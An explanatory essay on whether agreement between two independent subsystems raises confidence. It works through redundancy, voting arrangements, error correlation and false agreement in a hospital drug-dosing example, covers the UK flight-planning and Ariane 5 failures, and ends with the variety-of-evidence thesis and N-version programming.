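# Does agreement between two independent subsystems raise confidence? Redundancy and the limits of diversity in safety architectures

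## Redundancy, diversity and agreement

In engineering, redundancy means having more than one subsystem do or check the same job, so that one can fail without the whole system failing. Airliners carry several flight-control computers for this reason, and nuclear reactors have more than one way to shut down. Redundant subsystems can also be compared, and when two of them return the same answer, most people trust it more than they would trust either subsystem alone. How much more they should trust it depends on what could have caused the two to agree.

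The practice was already in use in the early nineteenth century, when the "computers" who produced mathematical tables were people. Dionysius Lardner wrote in *The Calculating Engine* (1834) that the surest check on their errors was to have independent people do the same calculation separately, and that using different methods made the check surer still. But he warned that they often made exactly the same mistake. Two of them had calculated the position of the star χ Cephei for the Astronomical Society's catalogue. Their results agreed in every figure, and a third person who examined the catalogue found no error, but the position was wrong. The astronomer who eventually suspected an error recalculated the position and at first got the same wrong number.

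### Two subsystems and a dose

A hospital might dose a drug by computer. A learned model reads the patient's record and recommends a daily dose. A rules program reads the same record and computes the dose the hospital's protocol permits, which is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, or half that if the kidneys clear the drug poorly. If the two doses are within 5% of each other, the order goes through. For a 60 kg patient with poor kidneys, the correct dose is 300 mg.

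The model and the rules program are the *subsystems*, the parts whose outputs the hospital compares. A *demand* is one input or situation to which the system must respond correctly, here one patient record. A subsystem *fails* on a demand when it returns a wrong output or none at all. A *fault* is the defect that causes the failure, and it can lie in a program for years before a demand triggers it. *Diversity* is redundancy in which engineers build the subsystems differently, in the hope that they fail on different demands. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes diversity as a protection against uncertainty that engineers use more when they know less about where a design might be wrong, or when the consequences would be worse.

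The two halves of the dose system are about as different as two programs can be. The learned model has no hand-written line that halves the dose for poor kidneys. Whatever adjustment it makes for them is encoded in a very large set of numbers, which training adjusted until the model's outputs resembled the examples in its data. If it is a language model, it also generates its answers from probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of six language models on three antibiotic-dosing cases between July and September 2025. The recommendations matched the doses in the medical literature 63% of the time on average, ranging from 28% for one model to 94% for another. When the same person repeated a prompt, the daily dose varied by between 0% and 1000%. These rates should not be applied to current models,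 but one of the errors is still instructive. A model correctly calculated how fast a 10 kg child's dialysis would clear the drug, then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day, where the literature supports 800 to 1,200 mg.

A symbolic subsystem applies rules or logic that someone wrote down. Given the same record, the rules program returns the same dose every time, and a pharmacist can trace which rule produced it. The rules take labour to write, and they do not cover cases their writers did not foresee. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 clinical systems, including one for which experts spent 18 months encoding the rules for staging tumours.

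A system can combine rules with a model and still produce only one output, which leaves nothing to compare. The antibiotic system in *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* inserts physician-written rules into the model's prompt. The model may or may not follow them, and it recommends one dose. The rules improve the model's instructions but don't add a second subsystem. *Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization* proposes a design closer to the hospital above, with deterministic safety rules working beside the model's synthesis.

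### What identical copies protect against

The cheapest form of redundancy is to run two copies of the same system. This works well against random hardware faults. If a power supply or memory chip fails in one unit, a copy in another room is unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. Design faults, which safety standards call systematic, are different because a mistake in the program is present in every copy, and an input that triggers it in one will trigger it in the other.

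On 28 August 2023, automatic flight-plan processing in the United Kingdom stopped because the primary system and its backup both failed on the same input. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traced the cause to a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software searched for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace and selected the code DVL, for Deauville in France. In the airline's plan, DVL stood for Devil's Lake, North Dakota, so the flight appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The primary system treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, as its designers intended. The secondary system took over, ran the same code on the same plan and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. Staff then entered plans by hand at about 60 an hour, compared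 with 800 an hour under automatic processing, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 people.

The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, which would have helped against a fire or a failed disk, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS, the company that runs the service, told the review that the secondary was there mainly to cover hardware failures, and that cost was the main obstacle to writing a second, different program. The design document required the software to handle duplicate waypoint names, but the supplier's programmers missed this. More than 15 million flight plans had gone through without exposing the omission. Anyone comparing the two systems' outputs over those years would have found perfect agreement, which would have shown only that the hardware was sound.

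The Ariane 5 rocket was lost on its maiden flight in 1996 after both of its inertial reference units failed for the same reason. The units, which measured the rocket's attitude, had identical hardware and software. The back-up failed first, and the active unit followed about a twentieth of a second later. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* attributes the loss to specification and design errors in the units' software.

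*SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) makes this division explicit in a catalogue of safety architectures for embedded processors, which lists the class of fault each one covers and where its parts must run to cover it. A checking program covers design faults even on the same processor as the program it checks, because its algorithm differs, but it covers random faults in that processor only if it runs on a different one. So a second server running the hospital's rules program protects against a server failure, but its agreement with the first is no evidence that the program implements the protocol correctly.

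### Four arrangements

Having two outputs settles nothing until someone decides what the system does with them.

In many protective systems *either subsystem can stop the process*. The process runs only while both agree that all is well, and any disagreement stops it. In the computerised protection of Canada's CANDU reactors, as Bishop describes it, two different computer systems each trigger a separate shutdown mechanism, with no comparison between them. The gain in safety can be large. In the figures for industrial shutdown devices in Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), a single device fails to respond to 3.3% of demands, while a pair in which either can trip the plant fails to respond to 0.14%. False trips double because either device can cause one. The 0.14% is close to 3.3% multiplied by itself, so it applies only to devices that seldom fail together.

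The opposite choice is that *both devices must agree before the system acts*. False trips become rare because one faulty device can no longer shut down the plant by itself, but one faulty device can now block a shutdown that the plant needs. Kenexis and Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems* both put the chance of a missed demand at twice that of a single device.

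Whether requiring agreement is cautious depends on which action requires it. If both subsystems must agree before the hospital *gives* the drug, either one can stop it, which is the cautious arrangement. If both must agree before an alarm *halts* an infusion that is already running, neither can stop the drug alone, which is the permissive arrangement. The engineering notation makes the two easy to confuse. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki call a pair that runs only while its members agree "2-of-2", and point out that the notation in the IEC 61508 standard for the same pair is "1oo2", one out of two, because it gives the number of votes needed to stop.

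With a third subsystem, the system can take a majority vote and continue with the answer that two of the three share, even if the other disagrees. This arrangement misses fewer demands and causes fewer false trips than a single device. However, according to PTQ (2024), a refining-industry journal, it does no better on missed demands than a pair in which either subsystem can trip, and no better on false trips than a pair in which both must.

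To estimate the size of the trade-off, suppose each subsystem misses 1% of dangerous demands and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless ones. Assume also *failure independence*, meaning that one subsystem's failure on a demand does not change the other's chance of failing.

| Arrangement | Dangers missed, per 10,000 dangerous demands | False alarms, per 10,000 harmless demands |
|---|---|---|
| One subsystem alone | 100 | 200 |
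| Either can stop the system | 1 | 396 |
| Both must agree to stop it | 199 | 4 |
| Two out of three to stop it | 3 | 12 |

Every figure below the first row depends on the subsystems being independent. If they always missed the same dangers, the middle column would be 100 in all four rows.

In the remaining arrangement, *one subsystem proposes and another checks*. The proposer does the difficult work, and the checker can only accept or refuse the result. An accepted proposal goes ahead, while a refusal triggers whatever response the designers have provided, such as a retry, a fallback or a call to a person. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version called Simplex for vehicles and drones, in which a learned controller operates until a runtime monitor detects a violation, and a simpler, verified controller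 then takes over. In the medical designs that Gorenshtein and colleagues call iterative validation, rules check the language model's answer, any errors go back into the prompt for another attempt, and the system declines to answer after a fixed number of failed attempts. These designs showed the largest median improvement over their baselines, 40%, compared with 9% for designs in which the rules merely processed the model's output. The reviewers rated all 21 studies at high risk of bias, so the ranking is more believable than the percentages.

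Real systems combine checks and votes. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how BMW's Personal Pilot L3 computes a separate safety constraint from each sensor channel and switches to a safe fallback trajectory if the car violates two or more of them. Because the check needs votes from at least two channels, one bad sensor cannot force the switch.

A checker also doesn't have to work out the full answer. This takes fewer resources but makes its approval weaker evidence that the answer is correct. If the hospital's rules program had enforced only a ceiling of 1,000 mg, it would have passed 600 mg for the patient who should get 300 mg. The program computes its own dose, so a match is stronger evidence than passing a ceiling check would be.

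### Masking a failure and supplying evidence

A redundant system can do two jobs that are easily confused. It can *mask* a failure by stopping one subsystem's wrong output from taking effect, so that the service continues. It can also supply *evidence* about whether a particular answer is right. An engineer judging how well the dose system masks failures asks how many wrong doses it will let through in a year. The pharmacist with one patient and two matching figures of 300 mg wants to know whether this dose is right. Agreement is supposed to help with the pharmacist's question, and how much it helps depends on how often the two subsystems would return the same wrong figure.

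Bishop compares three program versions that vote with a pair that shuts down on any disagreement, on the pessimistic assumption that all faulty versions are faulty in the same way. Let *p* be the chance that a version has no faults. The voting triple needs at least two fault-free versions, which has probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). The pair needs only one, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². At *p* = 0.9, the probability is 97% for the triple and 99% for the pair. At *p* = 0.5, it is 50% for the triple, no better than a single version, and 75% for the pair. However, the pair cannot keep running after a disagreement, because it cannot tell which version was right. In Bishop's account, Airbus gets some of both safety and continuity by using pairs of different computers that shut themselves down on disagreement and hand their functions over to other such pairs.

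Voting can even hide faults. When researchers run several versions of a program on the same inputs to test them, a disagreement is a reason to look for a fault. But if two programs share a fault and the third is correct, the vote goes against the correct one and the fault stays hidden. In one experiment that Bishop reviews, the researchers examined all three programs after every discrepancy and found 31 of 33 faults. In two others, the researchers counted a fault as detected only if a majority outvoted the faulty program, and they found 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. Bishop thinks the difference in procedure explains part of the gap.

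Disagreement is also more informative than agreement because, when a question has one right answer, two different answers show for certain that at least one subsystem has failed, whether or not the two are independent. Some questions have more than one right answer, however. In Bishop's example of a railway junction, it is equally safe to hold either of two trains, so two correct programs may choose differently. Dosing in severe kidney failure often allows several acceptable answers too, since experts themselves give ranges, and this is one reason for the hospital's 5% tolerance.

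Comparing two subsystems' answers can catch errors that differ, but not errors that match. Take the 60 kg patient again, whose correct dose is 300 mg. Suppose the model returns 450 mg because it was trained on few patients like this one, while a coding error makes the rules program skip the kidney adjustment and return 600 mg. This is a *coincident failure*, in which both subsystems fail on the same demand. Because the two doses are far apart, the order does not go through and a pharmacist reviews it. Now suppose instead that the record still holds last week's kidney results, from before the patient fell ill. Both subsystems treat the kidneys as healthy and return 600 mg. This is a *false agreement*, in which two subsystems give the same wrong answer, and the order goes through at twice the correct dose.

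Every false agreement is a coincident failure, but coincident failures always produce false agreement only when there is just one possible wrong answer. If the hospital's two subsystems only judged whether a proposed dose was safe, they would agree whenever both were wrong. If they calculate a dose in milligrams, there are hundreds of wrong answers, and two unrelated mistakes will rarely produce the same one. Matching wrong figures therefore usually have a common cause. Lardner reports the same six errors in thirteen sets of logarithm tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, whose compilers had copied from each other, back to a book printed at Gouda in 1628. People who do their own calculations can still repeat errors from a shared source. Charles Babbage, writing to Humphry Davy in 1822 about errors in astronomical tables, observed that "independent computers using the same tables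 will agree in the same errors."

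## How much an agreement proves

The pharmacist with two matching figures of 300 mg has an argument for trusting them. Both subsystems usually get the dose right. If both had gone wrong on this patient, they would probably have gone wrong in different ways and returned different figures. The figures match, so the dose is probably correct. This argument has four premises:

1. Each subsystem does better than chance.
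2. Given the correct answer, the subsystems' errors are independent.
3. Wrong answers scatter, so two of them seldom match.
4. The person relying on the agreement knows how reliable the subsystems are.

If all four are true, agreement is strong evidence. They can fail separately, and some failures cost much more confidence than others.

### Counting the ways to agree

Suppose two subsystems each answer a yes/no question, such as whether a proposed dose is safe, and each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right in 81% of cases, both are wrong in 1%, and they disagree in the remaining 18%. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, so the subsystems agree in 82% of cases. The chance that an agreed answer is right is therefore 81/82, or about 98.8%.

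Multiplying odds gives the same result. A subsystem that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 in its favour, and two independent ones that agree have odds of 81 to 1.

A more general formula covers the cases where the premises fail. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two error rates, *J* the chance that both subsystems are wrong on the same demand, and *m* the share of those joint errors in which the wrong answers match. The chance that both are right is 1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂ + *J*, where *J* goes back in because subtracting both error rates removes the joint errors twice. The chance of a false agreement is *mJ*. So:

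P(right, given agreement) = (1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂ + *J*) / (1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂ + *J* + *mJ*)

Independence makes *J* equal to *p*₁*p*₂, and a yes/no question makes *m* equal to 1.

### Better than chance

A subsystem that answers yes/no questions by tossing a coin has odds of 1 to 1 of being right. If it agrees with a subsystem that is right 90% of the time, the answer is still 90% likely to be right, because multiplying the odds by one leaves them unchanged. Replacing the coin with a subsystem that is right 60% of the time raises the figure to 93%. Agreement lowers confidence when both subsystems are right only 40% of the time. They share a wrong answer more often than a right one, so the agreed answer is right only 31% of the time.

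Chance accuracy depends on the number of possible answers. With four, a guesser is right 25% of the time. Two subsystems that are each right 40% of the time, and spread their errors evenly over the other three answers, are right 57% of the time when they agree, provided they err independently. Under the same condition, a mediocre subsystem can corroborate a good one.

A subsystem's average accuracy can also hide demands on which it does worse than chance. A model that is right about 90% of all patients may be wrong about most patients of one rare kind, and for those patients its agreement is evidence against the answer.

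### Errors that fall together

Engineers describe how far two subsystems' errors coincide with a number from −1 to 1, the *error correlation*, written ρ. To calculate it, they record a 1 for each subsystem whenever it is wrong and a 0 whenever it is right, and take the ordinary correlation between the two records. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to split the joint error rate into two terms:

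*J* = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that independence would produce, and the second is what correlation adds. Gorbett and colleagues apply the identity to false claims that two language models both accept, but it holds for errors on any set of demands. For two yes/no subsystems that are each right 90% of the time, it gives these figures:

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Both right | They agree | Right when they agree |
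|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 81.0% | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81.9% | 83.8% | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 85.5% | 91.0% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 90.0% |

At a correlation of 1, the subsystems are wrong on exactly the same demands, so agreement leaves confidence at the 90% that either gives alone. The table's correlation of 0.25 is close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured between language models' answers.

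The fourth column rises as the fifth falls. When subsystems are equally accurate, the more often a pair agrees, the weaker the evidence that an answer they agree on is correct. A hospital that chose between two equally accurate products by how often they matched its existing system would tend to pick the one that repeats more of that system's mistakes.

Even if nobody has measured the correlation, the two error rates limit the joint error rate *J*. The subsystems cannot fail together more often than the better one fails, so *J* is at most the smaller error rate. It is at least zero, or *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1 if that is positive. In Gorbett and colleagues' example, with error rates of 10% and 5%, the joint error rate is 0.5% if the errors are independent and can be as high as 5%, ten times that, if they are not.

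For a yes/no question, the chance that an agreed answer is right then ranges from 99.4% if the subsystems' errors are independent to 94.7% if they overlap completely. The lower figure is slightly worse than the 95% that the better subsystem achieves alone. With complete overlap, the weaker subsystem makes all of the better one's errors and some of its own, so the better one is right whenever they disagree. Setting those cases aside removes only correct answers by the better subsystem, which leaves a slightly higher share of errors among the rest.

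The correlation in this example is only 0.69, even though the weaker subsystem catches none of the better one's errors. Two subsystems with unequal error rates cannot reach a correlation of 1, so Gorbett and colleagues also report the correlation as a fraction of the highest value that the error rates allow.

The correlation term is often small beside the product of the error rates, as Gorbett and colleagues remark, but only for subsystems that fail often. When both subsystems have the same error rate *p*, the correlation term is larger if ρ exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0.11 for an error rate of 10% and 0.001 for an error rate of one in 1,000. The more reliable the subsystems, the riskier it therefore is for an engineer to assume that the correlation is zero. If two protection devices each fail on one demand in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands.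 A correlation of 0.1 raises that to about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

There is also no safe value to assume for the correlation between two programs' failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, report that research had found no simple way to set an upper bound on it. They expect the correlation to be positive because some demands are harder than others for all programmers.

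Lower correlation also doesn't always reduce joint errors, because the less correlated partner may be less accurate. Suppose the hospital wants a partner for a subsystem with a 5% error rate. One candidate also has a 5% error rate, and its errors correlate with the first subsystem's at 0.4. The other is built very differently, which halves the correlation to 0.2, but it is wrong 15% of the time. The joint error rate is 2.2% with the similar partner and 2.3% with the different one.

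### Wrong answers that match

When both subsystems are wrong, comparing their answers misses the error only if the answers match. If errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, two errors match a third of the time when there are four possible answers. For subsystems that are each right 90% of the time, the chance that an agreed answer is right is 98.8% with two possible answers, 99.6% with four, and 99.99% with a hundred.

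Real errors are rarely spread evenly, because some mistakes are easier to make than others. Suppose 80% of each subsystem's errors come from forgetting to halve the dose for poor kidney function, and the rest are split equally between two other wrong doses. When both subsystems are wrong, they now give the same answer 66% of the time, and the chance that an agreed answer is correct falls from 99.6% to 99.2%. Agreement is still strong evidence, because the errors remain independent and both subsystems are seldom wrong together.

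More often, the assumptions that errors scatter and that they are independent fail for the same reason. If the error correlation were 0.5 but joint errors still scattered evenly over three wrong answers, an agreed answer would be right 97.9% of the time. But whatever makes two subsystems fail on the same patient also tends to make them return the same wrong dose, as in last week's kidney results, when both returned 600 mg. If all the joint errors match, the figure is 94.0%, the same as for a yes/no question. The hospital therefore needs to know how many different wrong doses its subsystems actually return when a shared cause makes both fail, even if they could return hundreds.

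### Agreement about something rare

The 98.8% is an average over all agreements, whether on yes or on no. If one of those answers is rarely correct, the true figure for agreements on that answer can be very different.

Suppose the hospital's two subsystems also screen every order for a dangerous interaction that occurs in one order in 10,000. Each correctly flags 99% of the dangerous orders and correctly passes 99% of the harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Among a million orders, 100 are dangerous, and both subsystems flag 98 of them. Both also flag one in 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless orders, or about 100 false alarms. When both subsystems flag an order, it is dangerous only 49.5% of the time.

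The odds that the order is harmful start at 1 to 9,999, and each alarm multiplies them by 99. The first alarm brings the probability to about 1%, and the second raises it to only about 50% because the starting odds were so low. Across all the orders on which the two subsystems agree, they are right 99.99% of the time, because almost all of those orders are harmless.

Correlated errors do more damage here than in the earlier examples. If the correlation is 0.5 for both kinds of error, the subsystems share about 5,000 false alarms instead of 100, and a double alarm indicates real danger only 2% of the time. It may still be right to stop the order, since an unnecessary phone call does less harm than poisoning a patient. But staff who had been told that two 99%-accurate systems agreed would expect a much higher figure than 2%, and would probably soon start ignoring the alarms.

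### What a record of comparisons can show

Disagreement between the two subsystems reveals an error, but agreement alone does not prove that they are right, because the log would look the same if both had made the same mistake.

Suppose the hospital compares two yes/no subsystems on 1,000 patients and finds 100 disagreements. Exactly one subsystem was wrong in each, so there were at least 100 errors in 2,000 answers, an average error rate of at least 5%. The comparison can't show how much higher the rate is, because the subsystems could both be right in all of the other 900 cases or both wrong in all of them.

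To find out how often agreed answers are wrong, someone has to check them by another method. If pharmacists check 300 randomly chosen agreements and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of agreed answers are wrong. Hospitals are likely to skip this work, because comparison seemed to save them effort by letting them review only the disagreements.

### A rule that prefers conflict

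Some systems turn agreement into a confidence score by a rule of thumb. Hakim, Adil and colleagues (2025), in *SymRAG*, describe a question-answering system that can send a question to a symbolic reasoner, to a neural network, or to both. When both answer, each supplies a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system combines the two as follows:

- If the answers match, it multiplies the *lower* confidence by 1.2.
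- If the answers are of the same type but differ, it multiplies the *higher* confidence by 0.8.
- If the answers are of different types, such as a number and a name, it multiplies the average by 0.6.

With confidences of 0.5 and 0.9, the combined score is 0.60 when the subsystems agree and 0.72 when they disagree. Disagreement scores higher than agreement whenever one confidence is more than 1.5 times the other. The formula also has no stated upper limit, so two matching answers at 0.9 score 1.08, which cannot be a probability.

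Probability theory gives different numbers. If 0.5 and 0.9 are the chances that each subsystem is right, and errors are independent and spread evenly over a hundred possible answers, then an agreed answer is right 99.9% of the time. When the subsystems conflict, the more confident one is right 82% of the time. The rule's score for conflict is therefore a little low, but its score for agreement is far too low because it starts from the less confident subsystem, as if that subsystem's support could make the other's answer less likely to be right.

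On DROP, a set of questions that require arithmetic and counting over a paragraph of text, SymRAG's neural path alone answered 95.4% correctly and its symbolic path alone 31.6%. If each path's confidence equaled its accuracy, agreement would score 0.38 and conflict 0.76. Hakim and colleagues say the score helps the system decide whether to trust the combined answer or fall back on one component. With any threshold between those two values, the system would trust the combined answer when the paths conflict but not when they agree.

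No fixed multiplier, even a tuned one, can be right in general. How much an agreement should raise confidence depends on the error correlation and on how often wrong answers match, and the rule includes neither.

### Too good to be true

The calculations so far assume that the error rates and their correlation are known. In practice, people estimate them, usually under normal conditions, but something may have gone wrong that changes them all at once.

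In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues work through this problem with a police identity parade. Based on an experiment, they assume that each witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and 13% if he is innocent. They start from even odds of guilt and add a 1% chance that the parade is biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description. In a biased parade, each witness picks him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty.

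One identification raises the probability of guilt to 79% in this model, two raise it to 91%, and three to 94%. It then falls, to 88% with five unanimous witnesses and 59% with ten, and no number of unanimous witnesses raises it to 95%. In a fair parade, some of the ten would miss even a guilty suspect. Ten out of ten identifications are much more likely in a biased parade, where they are not evidence of guilt.

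Gunn and colleagues find the same reasoning in the Talmud, under which a defendant went free if all the judges condemned him. They also apply it to a computer that tests whether a number is prime by repeating a randomised check. A non-prime passes each round with probability at most one in four, so it should pass 64 rounds in a row with probability about 2⁻¹²⁸. But a stray memory error could flip one bit of the program and make every round pass. They put the chance of this at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month in memory without error correction, more than 2⁸⁰ times the chance expected from the test alone. Running more rounds on the same machine cannot reduce the chance of such an error.

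The paradox is less of a problem for a pair of subsystems than it sounds. In the parade model, the second witness still raises confidence, and would lower it only if about a quarter of all parades were biased. The drop in confidence also depends on witnesses often failing to identify a guilty man. Subsystems that are right 99.9% of the time should almost always agree, so their agreement is no sign that anything is wrong.

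More importantly, errors in shared data limit how much confidence agreement can give. Suppose that 1% of the hospital's records hold out-of-date kidney results, which lead both subsystems to return the same wrong dose, and that on the other 99% they perform like the 90%-accurate pair with four possible answers. Agreement then gives 98.4% confidence rather than 99.6%. Improving the subsystems could raise this to 99% at most, because even perfect ones would return the wrong dose when the record is out of date.

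Treating the reliabilities as exactly known can also cause a failure-free record to lower confidence in the pair. Littlewood and colleagues consider two shutdown programs with service records so long that an assessor takes their failure rates as certain, at one in 1,000 demands for one and one in 2,000 for the other. The assessor does not know how often they fail together and begins by treating every possible rate of joint failure as equally likely, which gives a middle estimate of 0.00025. After the pair handles 10,000 demands without either program failing, that estimate rises to 0.00042.

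The arithmetic is correct. If the programs must fail at those rates, a clean record is more likely when their failures fall on the same demands, because that leaves more demands on which neither fails. But at those rates the assessor should have seen about ten failures of one program and five of the other. Having seen none, the assessor should conclude that the "known" failure rates were wrong, but has ruled that out in advance. Littlewood and colleagues regard the result as clearly wrong and conclude that the shortcut is useful only when testing is long enough to produce some failures.

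### Two arguments for one safety claim

Agreement also matters when engineers argue that a system is safe. British defence standards once suggested supporting a safety claim with two separate "legs": statistical testing and a logical proof that the program meets its specification. If both legs support the claim, confidence ought to be higher than with either alone.

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) tested this idea with a probability model. The claim is that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The proof gives little support for the claim if the specification is wrong, and the tests give little support if the *oracle*, the means of judging whether each test result is correct, is wrong. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that a system always passes a check against a wrong specification or oracle.

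In the paper's most encouraging example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 about the claim, and the two together leave 0.045. Even here, multiplying the two doubts would give 0.014, which is too low by a factor of three. The example also depends on an unusual belief. In the paper's printed probabilities, the oracle is wrong 62% of the time when the specification is right, but only 29% of the time when the specification is wrong. The two flaws therefore tend not to occur together, although the paper gives their covariance as positive. With a positive covariance of the same size, the same formula gives a combined doubt of 0.09. In another of the paper's examples, where the flaws do tend to occur together, legs that leave doubts of 0.12 and 0.074 separately leave 0.062 together.

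A second leg can even lower confidence. In one case, an assessor begins 80.01% confident in the claim. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.59%, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone would raise it to 99.96%. Both together raise it to only 96.71%, so adding the proof to the tests lowers the assessor's confidence by more than three percentage points.

This happens because the assessor is almost certain that the specification is right, but thinks that a system checked against a right specification has less than a 1% chance of passing the proof. A system checked against a wrong specification always passes. So when the proof succeeds, the assessor's probability that the specification is wrong rises from about 0.04% to 3.7%, and a wrong specification makes a poor system more likely.

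Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs like these, and they say that some of the numbers look unrealistic. They also found no case in which adding tests to a successful proof lowered confidence in the claim. They prove that tests without a failure cannot lower confidence in a claim that the system *never* fails, because a perfect system is certain to pass them. The practical risk is that a check passes too easily when something upstream is wrong. If a hard check passes unexpectedly, its users should examine what it was checking against before counting the result as support.

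### Two instruments, or one instrument twice

This bears on an older question in the philosophy of science, whether evidence from varied sources always supports a hypothesis more than the same amount of evidence from one source. Philosophers call the claim that it does the *variety-of-evidence thesis*. The case for diversity in safety architectures is a specific form of this thesis.

Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, argued that the thesis has exceptions. In their approach, an instrument is either reliable and always reports the truth, or a randomiser that gives a positive report with some fixed probability whether or not the hypothesis is true. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an instrument is reliable, a randomiser gives a positive report 20% of the time, and the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. One positive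 report raises that probability to 69%. Positive reports from two independent instruments raise it to 84%, but two from the *same* instrument raise it to 88%. A randomiser that seldom gives positive reports is unlikely to give two, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument is reliable, which makes both reports more credible.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources in science do not usually behave like this. An economist who calculates a misleading correlation will get the same number by running the same command on the same data again. Claveau therefore replaced the randomiser with a source that is biased in one direction and always gives the same report. In the example above, a second report from the same source then leaves the probability of the hypothesis at 69%, while a report from a second, independent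 source still raises it to 84%. In this version, fully independent sources always do better than a single shared source.

Both kinds of unreliability occur in the dose system. A rules program repeats its coding errors, so running it again adds no evidence. A language model may give a different dose on the second attempt, as the antibiotic tests showed. If it gives the same dose several times, the hospital can rule out a random slip but still needs a different source to check for a consistent bias.

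When Claveau allowed sources to be *partly* independent, exceptions appeared again. Making two sources more independent sometimes lowered the support they gave, but only when the chance that a source was reliable was below 18%. These exceptions disappear under a different measure of partial independence.

The exceptions depend on how unreliability is defined. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes consider sources that are either honest but subject to random error, or biased but still somewhat sensitive to the truth, like a drug trial run by the manufacturer. They find that repeating a study with the same set-up can then support the hypothesis more than running one with a different set-up. Whether it does depends on how informative a positive result from a biased study is compared with one from an unbiased study, not on how likely bias was to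 begin with. According to the abstract of their full paper, *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, the thesis fails in a considerably smaller range of cases than in the earlier models.

Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, distinguish using different sources from testing different consequences of a hypothesis. They find exceptions to the thesis in which testing different consequences reduces support for the hypothesis, even when the source is probably reliable. For example, their formulas can be applied to a source that has an 80% chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, is equally likely to always say yes or always say no. Suppose each consequence holds 30% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Starting from even odds, two positive reports from this source on the same consequence raise the probability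 of the hypothesis to 65%, but positive reports on two different consequences raise it to only 61%. Two different consequences seldom both hold even when the hypothesis is true, so positive reports on both are stronger evidence that the source always says yes. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

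## Why separately built programs fail on the same inputs

The UK flight-planning systems failed together because they ran the same code. An obvious remedy is to have separate teams write the programs, but in practice such programs can still fail together far more often than independence predicts, even when the teams share nothing but the problem. In *N-version programming*, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s, several teams write programs from one specification without talking to each other, the programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's answer. Avizienis expected that teams working apart would seldom make similar errors, and some engineers went further and assumed that the programs would fail independently.

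### Hard and easy demands

Eckhardt and Lee showed why separately built programs fail on the same inputs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They considered all the programs that teams might write for a job. The *difficulty* of a demand, θ, is the share of those programs that fail on it, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Littlewood gives the example of an aircraft's flight-control software in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (1996). Programmers are more likely to get the software wrong for a landing in severe wind shear than for level flight in calm air.

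In this model, commissioning programs from two separate teams means drawing two programs at random, with neither draw affecting the other. On a demand of difficulty θ, the chance that both fail is therefore θ². But nobody knows which demand will come next, so the engineer has to average over all of them:

chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The average of θ is the failure rate of a typical single program, and the square of that average is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one demand to another, so it is positive unless all demands are equally hard. When it is positive, separately written programs will on average fail together more often than independence predicts.

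Suppose that a program has a 50% chance of failing on each of the hardest 1% of demands and a 0.01% chance of failing on each of the rest. A single program then fails on 0.51% of demands. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 26 demands in a million. Instead, both fail on 2,500, about 96 times as many, which corresponds to an error correlation of 0.49. When one program fails, the demand is 98% likely to be a hard one, so the chance that the other program also fails rises from 0.51% to 49%.

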